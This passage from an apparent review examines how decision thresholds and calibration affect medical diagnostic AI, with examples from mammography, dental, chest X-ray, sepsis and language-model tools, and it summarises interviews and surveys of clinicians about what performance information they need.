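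Blum and colleagues chose the thresholds themselves by maximising Youden's J. They first chose a single threshold for all the machines together, which was 23, and then one for each type of machine.

| | Siemens | Philips | GE | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 11,773 | 5,764 | 5,136 | 22,673 |
| Median score | 10 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Median score of cancers found at screening | 75 | 28 | 74 | 67 |
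| Flagged at a threshold of 23 | 23.5% | 5.0% | 22.7% | 18.6% |
| Sensitivity at a threshold of 23 | 90.5% | 65.7% | 90.5% | 83.8% |
| Threshold for this type of machine | 37 | 16 | 30 | – |
| Flagged at that threshold | 12.9% | 8.4% | 17.2% | 12.7% |
| Sensitivity at that threshold | 87.8% | 77.1% | 90.5% | 85.4% |

With separate thresholds, the program produced almost a third fewer flags than with a single threshold and found 111 of the 130 cancers instead of 109. With the single threshold, it missed 12 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found on Philips images, compared with 2 of 62 on Siemens images and 2 of 20 on GE images.

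A radiologist who followed up only the flagged women would have found the program most trustworthy on the Philips machines, where it missed the most cancers. At the single threshold, about 8% of the Philips flags were cancers, compared with 2.4% of the Siemens flags and 1.6% of the GE flags. Blum and colleagues could identify the missed cancers only because they had the results of the radiologists' own readings and the registry.

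The exact thresholds are less certain than the difference in scores between the machines. Blum and colleagues chose and tested the thresholds on the same data, because there were too few cancers to split the sample, and the sensitivity for Philips machines was estimated from only 35 cases. The simulation also treated every flag as a recall, without a radiologist's judgement. The difference in scores, however, is based on thousands of mammograms, and after adjustment for age, breast density and other characteristics of the women, the average score was still about ten points lower on Philips machines than on the others.

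The programme and its radiologists did not know about this difference at first, although iCAD had licensed the software for all three machines. An iCAD executive told the researchers that most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, but the company had not published a detailed account. Blum and colleagues suspect that the software was trained on too few Philips images, but also mention image processing and image quality as possible causes.

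Because ProFound AI shows a numerical score, the programme could apply a different threshold to each machine without iCAD's help. This creates a problem for radiologists, who usually read images from several machines in one sitting. A score of 28 is typical of a cancer on a Philips image, but on a Siemens image it is well below the threshold of 37. Even with a threshold set for Philips images, ProFound AI missed nearly a quarter of the cancers on them. Only iCAD could retrain the software, and Blum and colleagues consider that the programme might have to stop using it on Philips images.

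Hospitals can't solve this with a standard correction for each make of machine. In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) tested three unnamed AI systems on Swedish screening data. They set each system's threshold on one group of women so that it would detect as many cancers as two radiologists, then applied that threshold to another group. Thresholds set on GE images produced 63% to 442% more false positives on Philips images, depending on the system, and detected 11% to 33% more cancers. A threshold suited to GE machines was therefore too low for Philips machines in Sweden, whereas it would have been too high in St. Gallen.

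Schurz and colleagues found that the mix of patients used to set a threshold also matters. Thresholds set only on women in their forties raised false positives by 130% to 232% when applied to women of all screening ages. A hospital that tunes a product on whatever cases are easiest to collect could therefore make its threshold worse.

Radiologists may not be able to see what has impaired the AI's performance, because an image that looks good to an expert can still be unusual for the model. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) examined 28,278 mammograms using models from a public competition rather than commercial products. Higher X-ray exposure lowered the specificity of the combined AI models by 4.5% per standard deviation but had no clear effect on radiologists. Stronger compression of the breast slightly lowered the radiologists'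 specificity but not the AI's.

Some thresholds work at new sites. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (2023) simulated Mia as one of two readers on 275,900 mammograms from machines by four manufacturers, and found that screening with Mia was at least non-inferior to screening by two human readers for every manufacturer and site. The simulation kept one human reader, which limits the harm from a poor threshold, whereas the Aberdeen figures are for Mia alone. A hospital that read only the larger study might reasonably have expected Kheiron's threshold to work on its own Hologic machines, but the Aberdeen results suggest it should also have asked which model and software version the evidence covered.

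### One default for several findings

A single threshold can also be wrong when one product looks for several conditions. Al Fartousi, Buscot and Gernhardt (2026, *Diagnostic Performance of AI-Based Cloud Software Regarding the Detection of Endodontic Findings*) tested the dental program Diagnocat on three-dimensional scans from a practice in Karlsruhe. They compared its output for 358 root-filled teeth with the judgement of two experienced dentists and a professor who settled their disagreements.

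Al Fartousi and colleagues describe 0.50 as the manufacturer's fixed threshold and refer to its documentation. In the earlier test of Diagnocat, the manufacturer was asked for a threshold but did not specify one. A dentist who buys the program can't be expected to know whether it has a default threshold when two research teams can disagree about it.

For root canals that an earlier dentist had failed to treat, the AUC was 0.984, which is close to perfect, but at a threshold of 0.50 the program found only 69.6% of them. Lowering the threshold to 0.09 raised sensitivity to 97.5% and reduced specificity from 99.6% to 88.5%. These percentages imply 22 more untreated canals found and 31 more false alarms, or about 1.4 false alarms for each extra canal. Many would accept the extra false alarms, since a flag only prompts the dentist to look at the scan again.

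The best threshold differed greatly between findings. For crowns, 0.50 was already close to the best. For teeth whose root tip had been surgically removed, a threshold of 0.16 raised sensitivity from 26.7% to 83.3% but cut specificity from 100% to 71.6%. Al Fartousi and colleagues chose all these thresholds using the same teeth they tested them on, and warn that the gains may be smaller elsewhere. The gain for untreated canals is probably too large to be due entirely to chance, but the 0.09 threshold needs further testing before it is adopted.

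The program consistently underestimated the probability of inflammation at the root tip. Among teeth it gave a probability of about 0.5%, 45% had a lesion, so a dentist who relied on that figure to tell a patient the risk was negligible would have been wrong almost half the time. Lesions were very common in root-filled teeth at this practice (72% had one), which may explain part of the gap.

The researchers found these faults by comparing the program's output with two dentists' independent readings of every tooth. Because Diagnocat outputs a probability for each finding, a dentist could re-examine any tooth that scores 0.09 or more for an untreated canal, without waiting for the manufacturer. But a dentist wouldn't know to do this from the number alone, since a 9% probability looks low enough to ignore. The manufacturer would have to correct the probabilities themselves, separately for each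 finding.

### Two products that the hospital could not recalibrate

When a product shows only its findings, a hospital may be able to measure a poor operating point but not tell whether the threshold or the model is the cause. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* (Ardalı Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues, 2026) compared two commercial products on 1,707 chest X-rays at a university hospital in Ankara. Every patient also had a CT scan within two weeks, or within two days for conditions that change quickly. Radiologists used the CT to confirm each abnormality and then decided whether it was visible on the X-ray. Both products ran at their manufacturers' default thresholds.

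Counting each patient once, the two products compared as follows.

| | Product A: sensitivity | Product B: sensitivity | Product A: specificity | Product B: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung nodule | 76.9% | 46.3% | 90.3% | 95.3% |
| Fluid around the lung | 91.3% | 60.5% | 87.1% | 95.5% |

Product A found more, but it also raised more false alarms. This could happen if the two models were equally good and A's manufacturer had chosen lower thresholds, or if A were the better model. To tell which was true, the researchers would have needed the scores behind the findings, or the ability to set both products to the same specificity and compare their sensitivity. They report that they could not recalibrate the products because scores and adjustable thresholds were not available for both, and that adjusting only one would have made the comparison unfair.

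For a collapsed lung, the order was reversed. Product B found 17 of the 20 visible cases and product A found 12, a difference that could be due to chance. But only 4% of B's flags were correct, compared with 38% of A's, which means B raised roughly 400 flags to find its 17 cases and A raised about 30 to find its 12. A higher threshold might have made B's flags far more useful, but the hospital had no way to test this.

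The default thresholds also didn't suit both standard and portable X-rays. Product B found 72.3% of the cases of fluid around the lung on standard images, but 44.7% on images from portable machines, which hospitals use for patients too ill to leave their beds. Product A's sensitivity hardly changed. Product B would therefore be much less useful in an intensive care unit than in an outpatient clinic in the same building.

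The radiologists in Ankara could identify these problems because they had CT scans to compare with. Only the manufacturers could change the defaults, or let the hospital change them where a product had no setting for this. Other hospitals can't act on the results because Ardalı Düzgün and colleagues say they cannot disclose the products' names or software versions. All the patients had needed a CT, so they were probably sicker than most people who have a chest X-ray, and the share of correct flags would be lower in an ordinary clinic.

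### Corrections that do not transfer

Someone with access to the scores can recalibrate them, but the correction may be specific to the cases used to fit it. In September 2026, Vangala, Peddi and colleagues tested this in *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, using nine research models, not commercial products, and a public collection of children's chest X-rays. They held back some of the training images, used them to fit a temperature for each model, and measured calibration on the collection's official test set of 618 images.

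Temperature scaling lowered the average expected calibration error only from 0.172 to 0.169, and the error rose in 9 of 26 runs. The test images differed from the training images in some way that the collection's documentation doesn't explain. Vangala and colleagues trained another model to identify which of the two sets a normal X-ray came from, and it reached an AUC of 0.898, far better than chance.

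At thresholds chosen on the held-back images, the eight models that had started from existing networks found at least 96% of the children with pneumonia, but their specificity was only 56% to 67%. The correction probably failed because healthy children in the test set were getting scores that were too high, which temperature scaling can't correct. Platt scaling can, but it too would have needed cases that resembled the test set.

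Thresholds transferred poorly as well. Vangala and colleagues measured them by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. Thresholds from the held-back images gave 0.787, while the best possible thresholds for the test set would have given 0.870. Assuming what share of the children had pneumonia, and setting the threshold so that the model flagged that share, gave 0.863 without using any diagnoses from the test set. The Manila tuberculosis project used similar reasoning to choose its starting threshold.

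The rule worked here because well over half of the test images showed pneumonia and most of the models ranked the images well. In a screening programme where 1% of people are ill, a system that flagged only 1% would miss many of those who are ill unless its ranking were almost perfect. Vangala and colleagues do not recommend the rule for general use because a hospital may not have a reliable estimate of how common the disease is. A developer who says a model is calibrated should also say on which patients and equipment.

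### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and treatment works best when it starts early. Epic supplies US hospitals with a model that calculates a sepsis score for each patient every 15 minutes and can alert staff when the score reaches a threshold. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the first version on 38,455 hospital stays. Their paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), gives an AUC of 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, notes that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often gave false alarms, and that Epic disputed the study.

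Mia, the model used in Aberdeen, had an AUC of 0.95 and needed a new threshold, whereas the sepsis model had an AUC of 0.63 and hospitals needed a better model. Lowering its threshold would have found more sepsis cases but caused a great many more false alarms. Part of the disagreement with Epic was about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team says that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which the team considered too imprecise to show when sepsis began. Before a hospital compares a developer's figures with its own, it has to check that both are based on the same definition of the disease.

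Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, it uses a clinical definition of sepsis, and Epic's customers can train it on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had first tuned it locally. It performed better than the first version at every site. To compare the sites, Wong and colleagues found the threshold score that would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

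| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Even after local tuning, the same sensitivity required a score of 14 in Michigan and 37 in Atlanta. A doctor who moved from one to the other and kept interpreting scores the same way would be wrong about many patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that Epic recommended a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation, after which each health system chooses its own. On the figures above, 25 would have caught fewer than 60% of cases in Michigan and more than 60% at the other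 three sites. The same paper says that the score is not an absolute probability. This is consistent with the table, where the percentage of alerts that were correct is lower than the threshold score at all four sites.

Sensitivity also depends on which patients the analysis counts. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from a patient's first hour in hospital if no blood count was available yet, and left out patients who already met the criteria for sepsis by then. In Michigan this removed 30% of all sepsis cases. A threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches only about 42% of the total, so a doctor who heard only the 60% figure would expect too much of the system.

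Wong and colleagues suggest several possible reasons why the model's performance differed between sites. It did better where more patients arrived with sepsis than developed it in hospital, and worse in large referral hospitals with more complicated cases. They identified sepsis by applying standard criteria to health records rather than having doctors review each case. The alerts were also already in use, so they could have prompted the tests and antibiotics that count towards a diagnosis of sepsis. The rate of sepsis didn't change noticeably after the switch, which suggests this effect was small.

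This product gives hospitals more control than any other here. A health system can choose the threshold, retrain the model on its own patients and check the results against its own records, but bedside doctors still depend on whoever does that work. Even a well-chosen threshold produces many false alarms. At the scores in the table, staff would have to evaluate between 21 and 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis in the next 12 hours. As of August 2025, 95 organisations were using this version, and more than 100 were still using the first version.

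### Language models that give a list of diagnoses

Developers can build a conventional classifier with calibrated scores and set thresholds on top of a language model. The diabetes system DIASENTINEL is one example. But many people use language models by describing a patient and asking what the illness might be. The model answers with a list of diagnoses, sometimes with a percentage beside each, and often has no set threshold that separates "disease present" from "disease absent".

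Aletheia is a diagnostic system from Soroti University in Uganda, designed for rural health workers who may see more than 80 patients a day. It runs on an ordinary laptop without an internet connection. Walusimbi, Oguti and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia*, trained a small language model on cases covering 50 conditions and tested it on ten cases. The model ranked the correct diagnosis first in eight cases and in the top three in all ten. Its expected calibration error was 27.5 percentage points. Walusimbi and colleagues describe the model as somewhat overconfident and say that its calibration was worst for the most dangerous conditions.

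Ten cases are far too few to measure calibration. If a perfectly calibrated model is 80% confident in each of ten diagnoses and the analyst groups them all together, chance alone will produce an average calibration error of about 0.10. If instead the model's confidence varies enough to put each case in its own group, the average rises to about 0.33. A result of 0.275 could therefore come from a well-calibrated model or a poorly calibrated one. The test cases also came from the same templates as most of the training data, so the model may do worse with real patients.

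Given their result, Walusimbi and colleagues chose not to show percentages, because they reasoned that health workers will read any percentage next to a diagnosis as a probability. Their program lists the diagnoses in order, with a severity label and a bar whose length reflects the model's estimate. This is safer than printing "85%", although the bar still conveys the same unreliable number less exactly. The program first asks further questions, then suggests tests, and offers a likely diagnosis only after the health worker has entered the test results.

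The closest thing Aletheia has to an operating point is how far down its list of diagnoses the health worker investigates. A health worker who investigated only the first diagnosis would have found eight of the ten illnesses in the test. One who investigated the first three would have found all ten, but would also have run many more unnecessary tests. Two colleagues in the same clinic could therefore use the program with quite different sensitivities and not know it. The developers influence this choice through the length and order of the list and the severity labels, but the health worker makes it. The health worker has more freedom than a fixed flag would allow but knows less about the consequences, because nobody has measured how often the second or third diagnosis is correct in real patients.

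In this case the developers found the problem themselves, and only they can recalibrate the model. Health workers can correct an assessment and save it, and the program will offer the corrected version for similar patients, but the correction doesn't change the model or its confidence. All data stays on the laptop, which protects patients' privacy but prevents the developers from seeing the errors. The developers plan a study of at least 500 patients. Spread evenly over 50 conditions, 500 patients would give ten for each, enough to check the model's confidence overall but not for any one disease.

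## Interviews and surveys: what clinicians know and ask for

Clinicians who use diagnostic AI every day rarely have the confirmed diagnoses that exposed poor operating points in Aberdeen, St. Gallen and Ankara, so they depend on what others tell them and what they notice at work. Researchers have used interviews, observation and questionnaires to find out what clinicians know and what they want to know. Many of the clinicians' questions are about the calibration stage, though few clinicians would call it that.

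### What pathologists asked about a grading assistant

Pathologists grade prostate cancer by examining biopsy tissue under a microscope and judging how aggressive the cancer looks. They assign a grade group from 1 (least aggressive) to 5, which influences treatment. For *Hello AI* (2019), Cai, Winter and colleagues studied what information doctors look for when they first encounter an AI assistant. They interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a neural network's predictions for prostate biopsies.

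Heatmaps and similar explanations concern single outputs. Before using the assistant, the pathologists also wanted to know its general strengths and limits, its point of view and what its designers had optimised it for. They compared this to what they know about a colleague they ask for a second opinion. A pathologist who knows that a colleague tends to grade severely can allow for that when they disagree.

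The same group later sorted the requests into four kinds. The last column of the table shows how each relates to the calibration stage.

| Kind of information | What pathologists wanted to know | Related calibration choice |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities and limitations | How well does the assistant perform overall, and on cases that people find difficult? | Sensitivity and specificity, overall and by type of case |
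| Functionality | What information does it use? Does it have the patient's history? | None |
| Medical point-of-view | Whose diagnoses did it learn from? Does it grade severely or leniently? | The cut-offs between grades, in part |
| Design objective | Did the designers favour sensitivity or specificity? Did they mean it to work alone, or to make up for common human errors? | The decision threshold and the reason for it |

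A pathologist who asks about the design objective is in effect asking whether the developer chose something like threshold A or threshold B in the earlier screening example. The "medical point-of-view" is harder to determine because an assistant can grade severely for two reasons. The pathologists who labelled the training cases may have been severe graders, or the developer may have set the cut-offs between grades low. Disclosing the cut-offs would therefore answer only part of the question. A developer can move a cut-off in an afternoon, but has to relabel cases and retrain the model to change what it learned from those labels.

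### Questions the developers couldn't answer

In *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2021) report that their team at Google tried to answer such questions while preparing training slides for 20 pathologists who would use a prostate cancer assistant in a study. The team could not answer several of the questions.

The engineers had standard performance figures, such as precision (positive predictive value) and recall (sensitivity). The pathologists couldn't use these to make decisions, partly because they didn't know their own figures for the same kinds of case. They wanted figures that took their own first impression as the starting point. For example, a pathologist who thinks a case is grade group 2 would want to know how likely she is to be grading it too high, and how likely the model would be to do so.

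The team had begun comparing the model with general pathologists to measure its benefit, and extended this work to answer the question. The model was particularly good at telling grade group 1 from grade group 2, and could help pathologists avoid grading a group 1 cancer as group 2. For this reason, the slides included a rule that a pathologist who is unsure between the two groups should "carefully consider the AI's suggestion in order to avoid overcalling" when the assistant's answer is group 1. In feedback after the study, users named this as the most useful part of the training.

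The rule applies when the pathologist is already unsure, and indicates which way she is likely to be wrong. It doesn't cover the reverse case, where she leans towards group 1 and the assistant's answer is group 2. It also holds only for the setting the team tested. If the developers later moved the cut-off so that the model assigned more cases to group 1, some of those cases would be group 2, and the same rule could lead pathologists to undergrade them.

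Other answers required new data. Pathologists asked how the assistant handled crushed tissue and certain growth patterns that people find hard to grade. The team had collected labels for the cancer grade but not for these features, and at first decided against paying experts to add them. Later, when the model stopped improving, the engineers had cases relabelled to find its weak points, and could then use the same labels to answer the pathologists. Different engineers also knew about different quirks of the model. For example, it sometimes divided a single gland into a cancerous half and a healthy half, a mistake no pathologist would make. Nobody had collected these quirks in one place until someone had to write the slides.

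When asked about the design objective, pathologists objected far more strongly to missed tumours than to false alarms, because they would check any area the assistant marked but might never look again at one it left unmarked. In response, the team tuned the model to miss fewer patches of tumour, and collected and annotated more of the cases that pathologists find tricky for retraining. Some users were also alarmed that the assistant might overcall the most severe growth pattern, so how serious a false alarm was depended on the grade.

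This is one team's account of its own product, but it suggests another reason for the gaps that auditors find in published documents. A developer may leave out how a model performs on crushed tissue, or why it favours specificity, because nobody in the company has worked it out. In that case, a hospital that demands the answer may be asking for new work, which takes longer than releasing an existing file.

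### Three departments, three opaque tools

For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI* (2022), Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina spent over 500 hours with 40 radiologists in three departments of an American teaching hospital, which they call Urbanside. Each department used an AI tool that had good published results but gave no reasons for its output. The radiologists had much less information than the pathologists in the Google study, who had training slides. In all three departments, the radiologists formed their own opinion before opening the AI result.

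| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age in children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | CT scans | Mammograms | X-rays of the hand |
| What the tool showed | Circles around suspected nodules | Shapes marking suspicious areas | An age in years and months, with "normal" or "abnormal" |
| Agreement with the radiologist's first opinion | In a minority of cases | Infrequent | In about a third of cases |
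| Usual response to disagreement | Examined the area again and often changed the diagnosis | Glanced at the area and dismissed the result | Looked at the same X-ray again and rarely changed the result |

A leader of AI research at Urbanside told Lebovitz and colleagues, "I don't think you need to do any explaining", as long as users see evidence of good performance. This is close to the philosophers' case for trusting a proven black box. However, two of the three departments studied there did not use the AI results despite published evidence of good performance. Lebovitz and colleagues attribute the difference between departments partly to time and equipment. Radiologists reading a CT scan can scroll through the tissue around a marked spot and change the contrast until they understand what is there. Breast radiologists saw more than 100 patients a day, at less than three minutes each, and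 a hand X-ray shows little more on a second look.

The radiologists mostly asked why the tool had marked one spot and not another that looked the same. They don't seem to have asked about thresholds, but a low threshold could explain part of what the breast radiologists saw. Their tool often marked areas they considered normal, and one spoke of "blowing off" many of its results. If the manufacturer had set a low threshold, it was reasonable to dismiss most of the marks, but the absence of a mark would have been informative. The radiologists gave that absence little weight, and one said that a radiologist with a concern couldn't skip a biopsy just because the tool had found nothing.

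Lebovitz and colleagues did not investigate the thresholds, and without long-term follow-up of the patients they could not tell whether the radiologists were right to dismiss the results. They describe one case in which a radiologist called a woman back because of an area the tool had not marked. After more imaging, a second radiologist judged the area benign. A single case can't show that areas the tool leaves unmarked are generally benign, but a department could find out by recording such cases.

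Clinicians elsewhere have also asked for an explanation when an accuracy figure might have helped them more. In *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making* (2025), a British biomedical scientist recalls that CellaVision, a system for classifying blood cells, flagged an odd pattern that suggested a rare anaemia. It gave no rationale, and staff were "unsure how much to trust its recommendation". An explanation might have told them which cells to look at, but they needed to know how often such flags are correct to decide how much to trust this one.

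Without that figure, many clinicians compare the system's output with their own judgment. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2024), a review of interview studies, reports that many people found an AI system credible if it agreed with clinicians' opinions. Agreement is a poor test of a threshold, because a system set to flag only obvious disease will agree with a competent doctor nearly every time it flags someone, but may still miss the difficult cases she wanted help with.

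### Judging the existing formats

Several organisations have designed standard documents to inform users about a model. In *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026), Mingels, Piehl and colleagues interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts, nearly all in Dutch, and showed them three of these documents, which a researcher had filled in for the same model. A model card is a one- or two-page summary that developers write mainly for other developers. Model Facts is a similar summary for clinicians, based on the boxes that list a drug's benefits and risks. TRIPOD-AI is a checklist for scientific papers about prediction models.

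The participants liked the model card least and the first page of Model Facts most, but considered none of the three sufficient. Model Facts lacked the number of patients in the training data, the criteria for including them, and the class balance (how many patients had each outcome). Clinicians wanted the class balance mainly to check whether patients like theirs were in the data. The class balance also matters for calibration if the clinic sees a different mix of sick and healthy people than the training data contained.

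The clinicians did not think the AUC was enough to judge a model's performance. One pointed out that a model with an AUC of 0.88 is still not good if its balance of sensitivity and specificity doesn't suit the clinical question. Some participants asked for sensitivity and specificity with the relevant thresholds, information that most of the audited documents omit. Both groups suggested translating these measures into false positives and false negatives, which doctors know from their training. Another clinician could work out what each measure meant, given time, but still couldn't say whether a particular value was good. To judge that, a doctor needs something to compare the value with, such as her own performance or the results at another threshold.

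These were small groups of volunteers from specialist hospitals, and 18 of the 26 invited clinicians did not take part. Everyone saw the three documents in the same order, which may have influenced the ranking. The complaint about the AUC is more reliable than the ranking because it follows from what the AUC measures.

### A threshold without an action

Even a clinician who knows both the score and the threshold may not know what to do. In *A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives*, Benda, Desai and colleagues (2026) discussed a tool that estimates a pregnant woman's risk of depression after birth and recommends a mental health referral when the risk is above 30%. They interviewed 18 patients, eight health professionals and a group of AI developers.

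One health professional considered a patient with a risk of 32%. She saw that this was above the threshold but not very high, and asked, "what do I do with this information?" She didn't know whether to call the obstetrician, the social worker or the psychiatrist. A patient looking at the same scale assumed that treatment would start at about 75% or 80%, and worried about "those people in the middle".

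The patient's guess was far from the tool's actual rule, and the two imply opposite views of which error is worse. If the percentages are calibrated, a threshold of 30% treats a missed case as about 2.3 times as bad as an unnecessary referral. A threshold of 75% or 80% would treat the unnecessary referral as three or four times as bad as the missed case. Most people would probably reject that second weighting if it were put to them in words, at least if a referral only meant a conversation with a specialist. But some patients feared that a high score could lead child protective services to get involved, and for them an unnecessary referral could be very harmful. A developer who considered only the burden of an appointment would miss this harm. The patient advocates in Birch and colleagues' survey also wanted their preferences considered.

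While the patient needed the reason for the threshold, the nurse needed a local procedure specifying who calls whom when a patient crosses it. A hospital has to write that procedure itself.

### How many errors people will accept

Giving hospitals and patients a say in thresholds requires asking them which errors they would tolerate. In *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (2026) mailed a questionnaire to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 other adults in Sweden. They described three situations and how well humans perform in each, then asked how many cases an AI should be allowed to miss and how many to refer unnecessarily. In one situation, a nurse decides which patients with chest pain need a referral.

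| | Nurse (human benchmark) | AI acceptable to physicians | AI acceptable to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referred, of 100 people with a true emergency | 84 | 95 | 100 |
| Referred, of 100 people who don't need it | 66 | 50 | 50 |

Physicians would accept an AI that missed five emergencies in 100, while the public would accept no misses. *AI must outperform physicians*, from the University of Gothenburg, attributes this to differences in how the two groups weigh missed cases against unnecessary tests. The figures don't quite establish that, because both groups set the same limit on unnecessary referrals. Physicians may instead accept some misses because they know from experience that no test catches everything.

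Physicians and the public both asked for a better detector than the nurse, and moving a threshold cannot produce one. By the signal detection formula from the discussion of oversight, the nurse's detection ability is about 0.6, and the physicians' standard requires about 1.6. No finite detection ability would meet the public's standard, because it allows no misses.

The survey also didn't require respondents to trade missed emergencies against unnecessary referrals, as anyone setting a threshold must. They could ask for fewer of both. Suppose a developer built an AI that just met the physicians' standard, then lowered its threshold to catch 99 emergencies in 100, closer to what the public wanted. If the scores of patients with and without emergencies follow normal curves of equal width, the AI would now refer about 75 of every 100 people who didn't need a referral, which is worse than the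 nurse. A survey could find out whether the public would accept that by asking people to choose among several operating points of the same system.

About 45% of the physicians and 31% of the public replied. Random sampling makes this better evidence than a poll of volunteers, though people with strong views on AI may have been more likely to answer.

Smaller surveys also found that people hold AI to a high standard. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* describes a poll of 44 staff at a Danish radiology department, including secretaries, about X-rays of arthritic knees. On average, they would accept an error rate of 11.3% from humans but 6.8% from AI. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* (2025), a survey of Australian dermatologists, 30.3% said an AI's error rate must match that of the best dermatologist.

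A single error rate is a poor way to state such a standard, because it counts misses and false alarms equally. In the earlier example of 10,000 people, of whom 100 were ill, threshold A misclassified 19.9% and threshold B 5.2%. A limit of 6.8% would exclude A and allow B, even though A finds more of the disease. It would also allow a system that never flagged anyone, because that system would be wrong in only 1% of cases.

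### Do developers know what their settings mean?

Arvidsson and colleagues observe that developers largely set the performance targets for medical AI, and that it is often unclear how far they consider users' preferences. Interviews suggest that many developers know they lack the clinical knowledge to do this well. An AI expert in the Dutch study said that a developer without much clinical background finds it very difficult to judge what is critical and what to report. Several of the experts thought that developers and clinicians should define a model's limitations and warnings together. In interviews by Benda and colleagues, one developer said their own research lacked patients' views, but doubted that developers were the right people to collect them.

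Another expert in the Dutch study said that developers often try to get the AUC as high as possible. A developer who does this can finish a model without deciding how many false alarms to accept for each detected case. That decision then comes late, and may be made with a default such as 0.5 or Youden's J, without any discussion of patients. The Google team discussed its users' needs and employed people from a health division, but it learned how strongly pathologists felt about missed tumours only while preparing the training slides.

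Developers usually know the threshold and how the model behaves at other thresholds, while clinicians know more about what happens to a patient after a missed tumour or a needless biopsy. Neither group can judge whether the threshold is good without the other's knowledge. A more direct test, which none of these studies reports trying, would be to ask developers how many false alarms their own product produces at its threshold for each extra case it finds, and whether they would defend that figure to a doctor.

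### Asking for information and using it

Not all clinicians want detailed information about AI. For *Transparency Fallacy* (2025), Aranovich and Matulionyte interviewed 12 health professionals in Australia and New Zealand. Most wanted to know that a product contained AI, how it fitted into their work and how to use it. They thought other information was more relevant to regulators, researchers and the people who buy equipment. Aranovich and Matulionyte warn against assuming that more information makes use safer, since clinicians often don't read labels and may already have too much to read. In *Clinician perspectives on explainability in AI-driven closed-loop neurotechnology* (2025), only three of the 20 clinicians showed interest, without being prompted, in formal methods of explanation such as rankings of the factors behind an output.

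The pathologists may have answered differently because of how the researchers asked. Cai and colleagues showed them predictions while they graded biopsies. A pathologist who disagrees with an assistant about a particular biopsy has an immediate reason to ask whether it grades severely, but someone talking about medical AI in general does not. The Australian answers also fit a division of labour in which the hospital's purchasers examine the threshold and the clinician receives a short instruction based on it. That instruction would be enough for judging single outputs only if it included the operating point or something derived from it, like the Google team's rule.

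Interviews can reveal questions that developers hadn't thought of, but not whether answering them improves diagnoses. Clinicians may ask for information that they later ignore, and may not ask for information that would help them. Mingels and colleagues note that many clinicians in their study seemed to lack a detailed understanding of AI, which may have limited what they could ask for. A doctor who doesn't know that somebody chose a threshold is unlikely to ask what it is. Questionnaires can make too many items seem important, because it is easy to agree that each one is. Among the Australian dermatologists, 91% rated accuracy and performance indicators as essential or highly important for trusting AI, and at least 77% said the same of the system's limitations, data, purpose and benefits. Yet 41% felt they had too little experience to judge how accurate current tools are.

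In the Google study, remembering the rule about grade groups 1 and 2 may have helped pathologists use the assistant. Of the 17 who gave feedback, nine mentioned the rule when asked what they remembered. Those nine graded 78% of cases correctly with the assistant and 71% without it, while the other eight graded 72% and 69% correctly. The groups were close without the assistant, so a difference in general skill probably doesn't explain the whole gap. But the researchers made this comparison only after seeing the feedback, and they say that it can't show causation. Pathologists who paid more attention to the assistant may have been more likely both to remember the rule and to benefit from the AI. The study also had no group that used the assistant without the training slides and weekly reminders.

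## Experiments: does disclosure improve expert judgement?

Clinicians say they want to know more about the AI systems they use, but only an experiment can show whether this information improves their diagnoses. Researchers have tested several kinds of disclosure, including the reasons for an output, its probability, and the system's accuracy or error rates. None of the experiments discussed here disclosed the decision threshold to clinicians, let them change it, or varied the trade-off between sensitivity and specificity. They provide only indirect evidence about thresholds, so it helps to know first how much a threshold should matter to a doctor who reasons correctly.

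### How far a flag should move a doctor's estimate

Suppose a clinician estimates a patient's risk of disease at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and then sees that the system has flagged the patient. If the clinician's errors and the system's are unrelated, the flag multiplies those odds by 4.75 under threshold A and by 16 under threshold B, as in the earlier example of a doctor who disagrees with the system.

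Threshold A (sensitivity 95%, specificity 80%): 1/9 × 0.95/0.20 = 0.53, a risk of 35%

Threshold B (sensitivity 80%, specificity 95%): 1/9 × 0.80/0.05 = 1.78, a risk of 64%

The patient and the flag are the same in both settings, but the correct probabilities differ by 29 percentage points. A doctor who considers the two settings equally likely should estimate 44%, which is 9 points too high for A and 20 points too low for B.

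The threshold matters less here if the system does not flag the patient, because the risk falls to 0.7% under A and 2.3% under B, and many doctors would do nothing more in either case.

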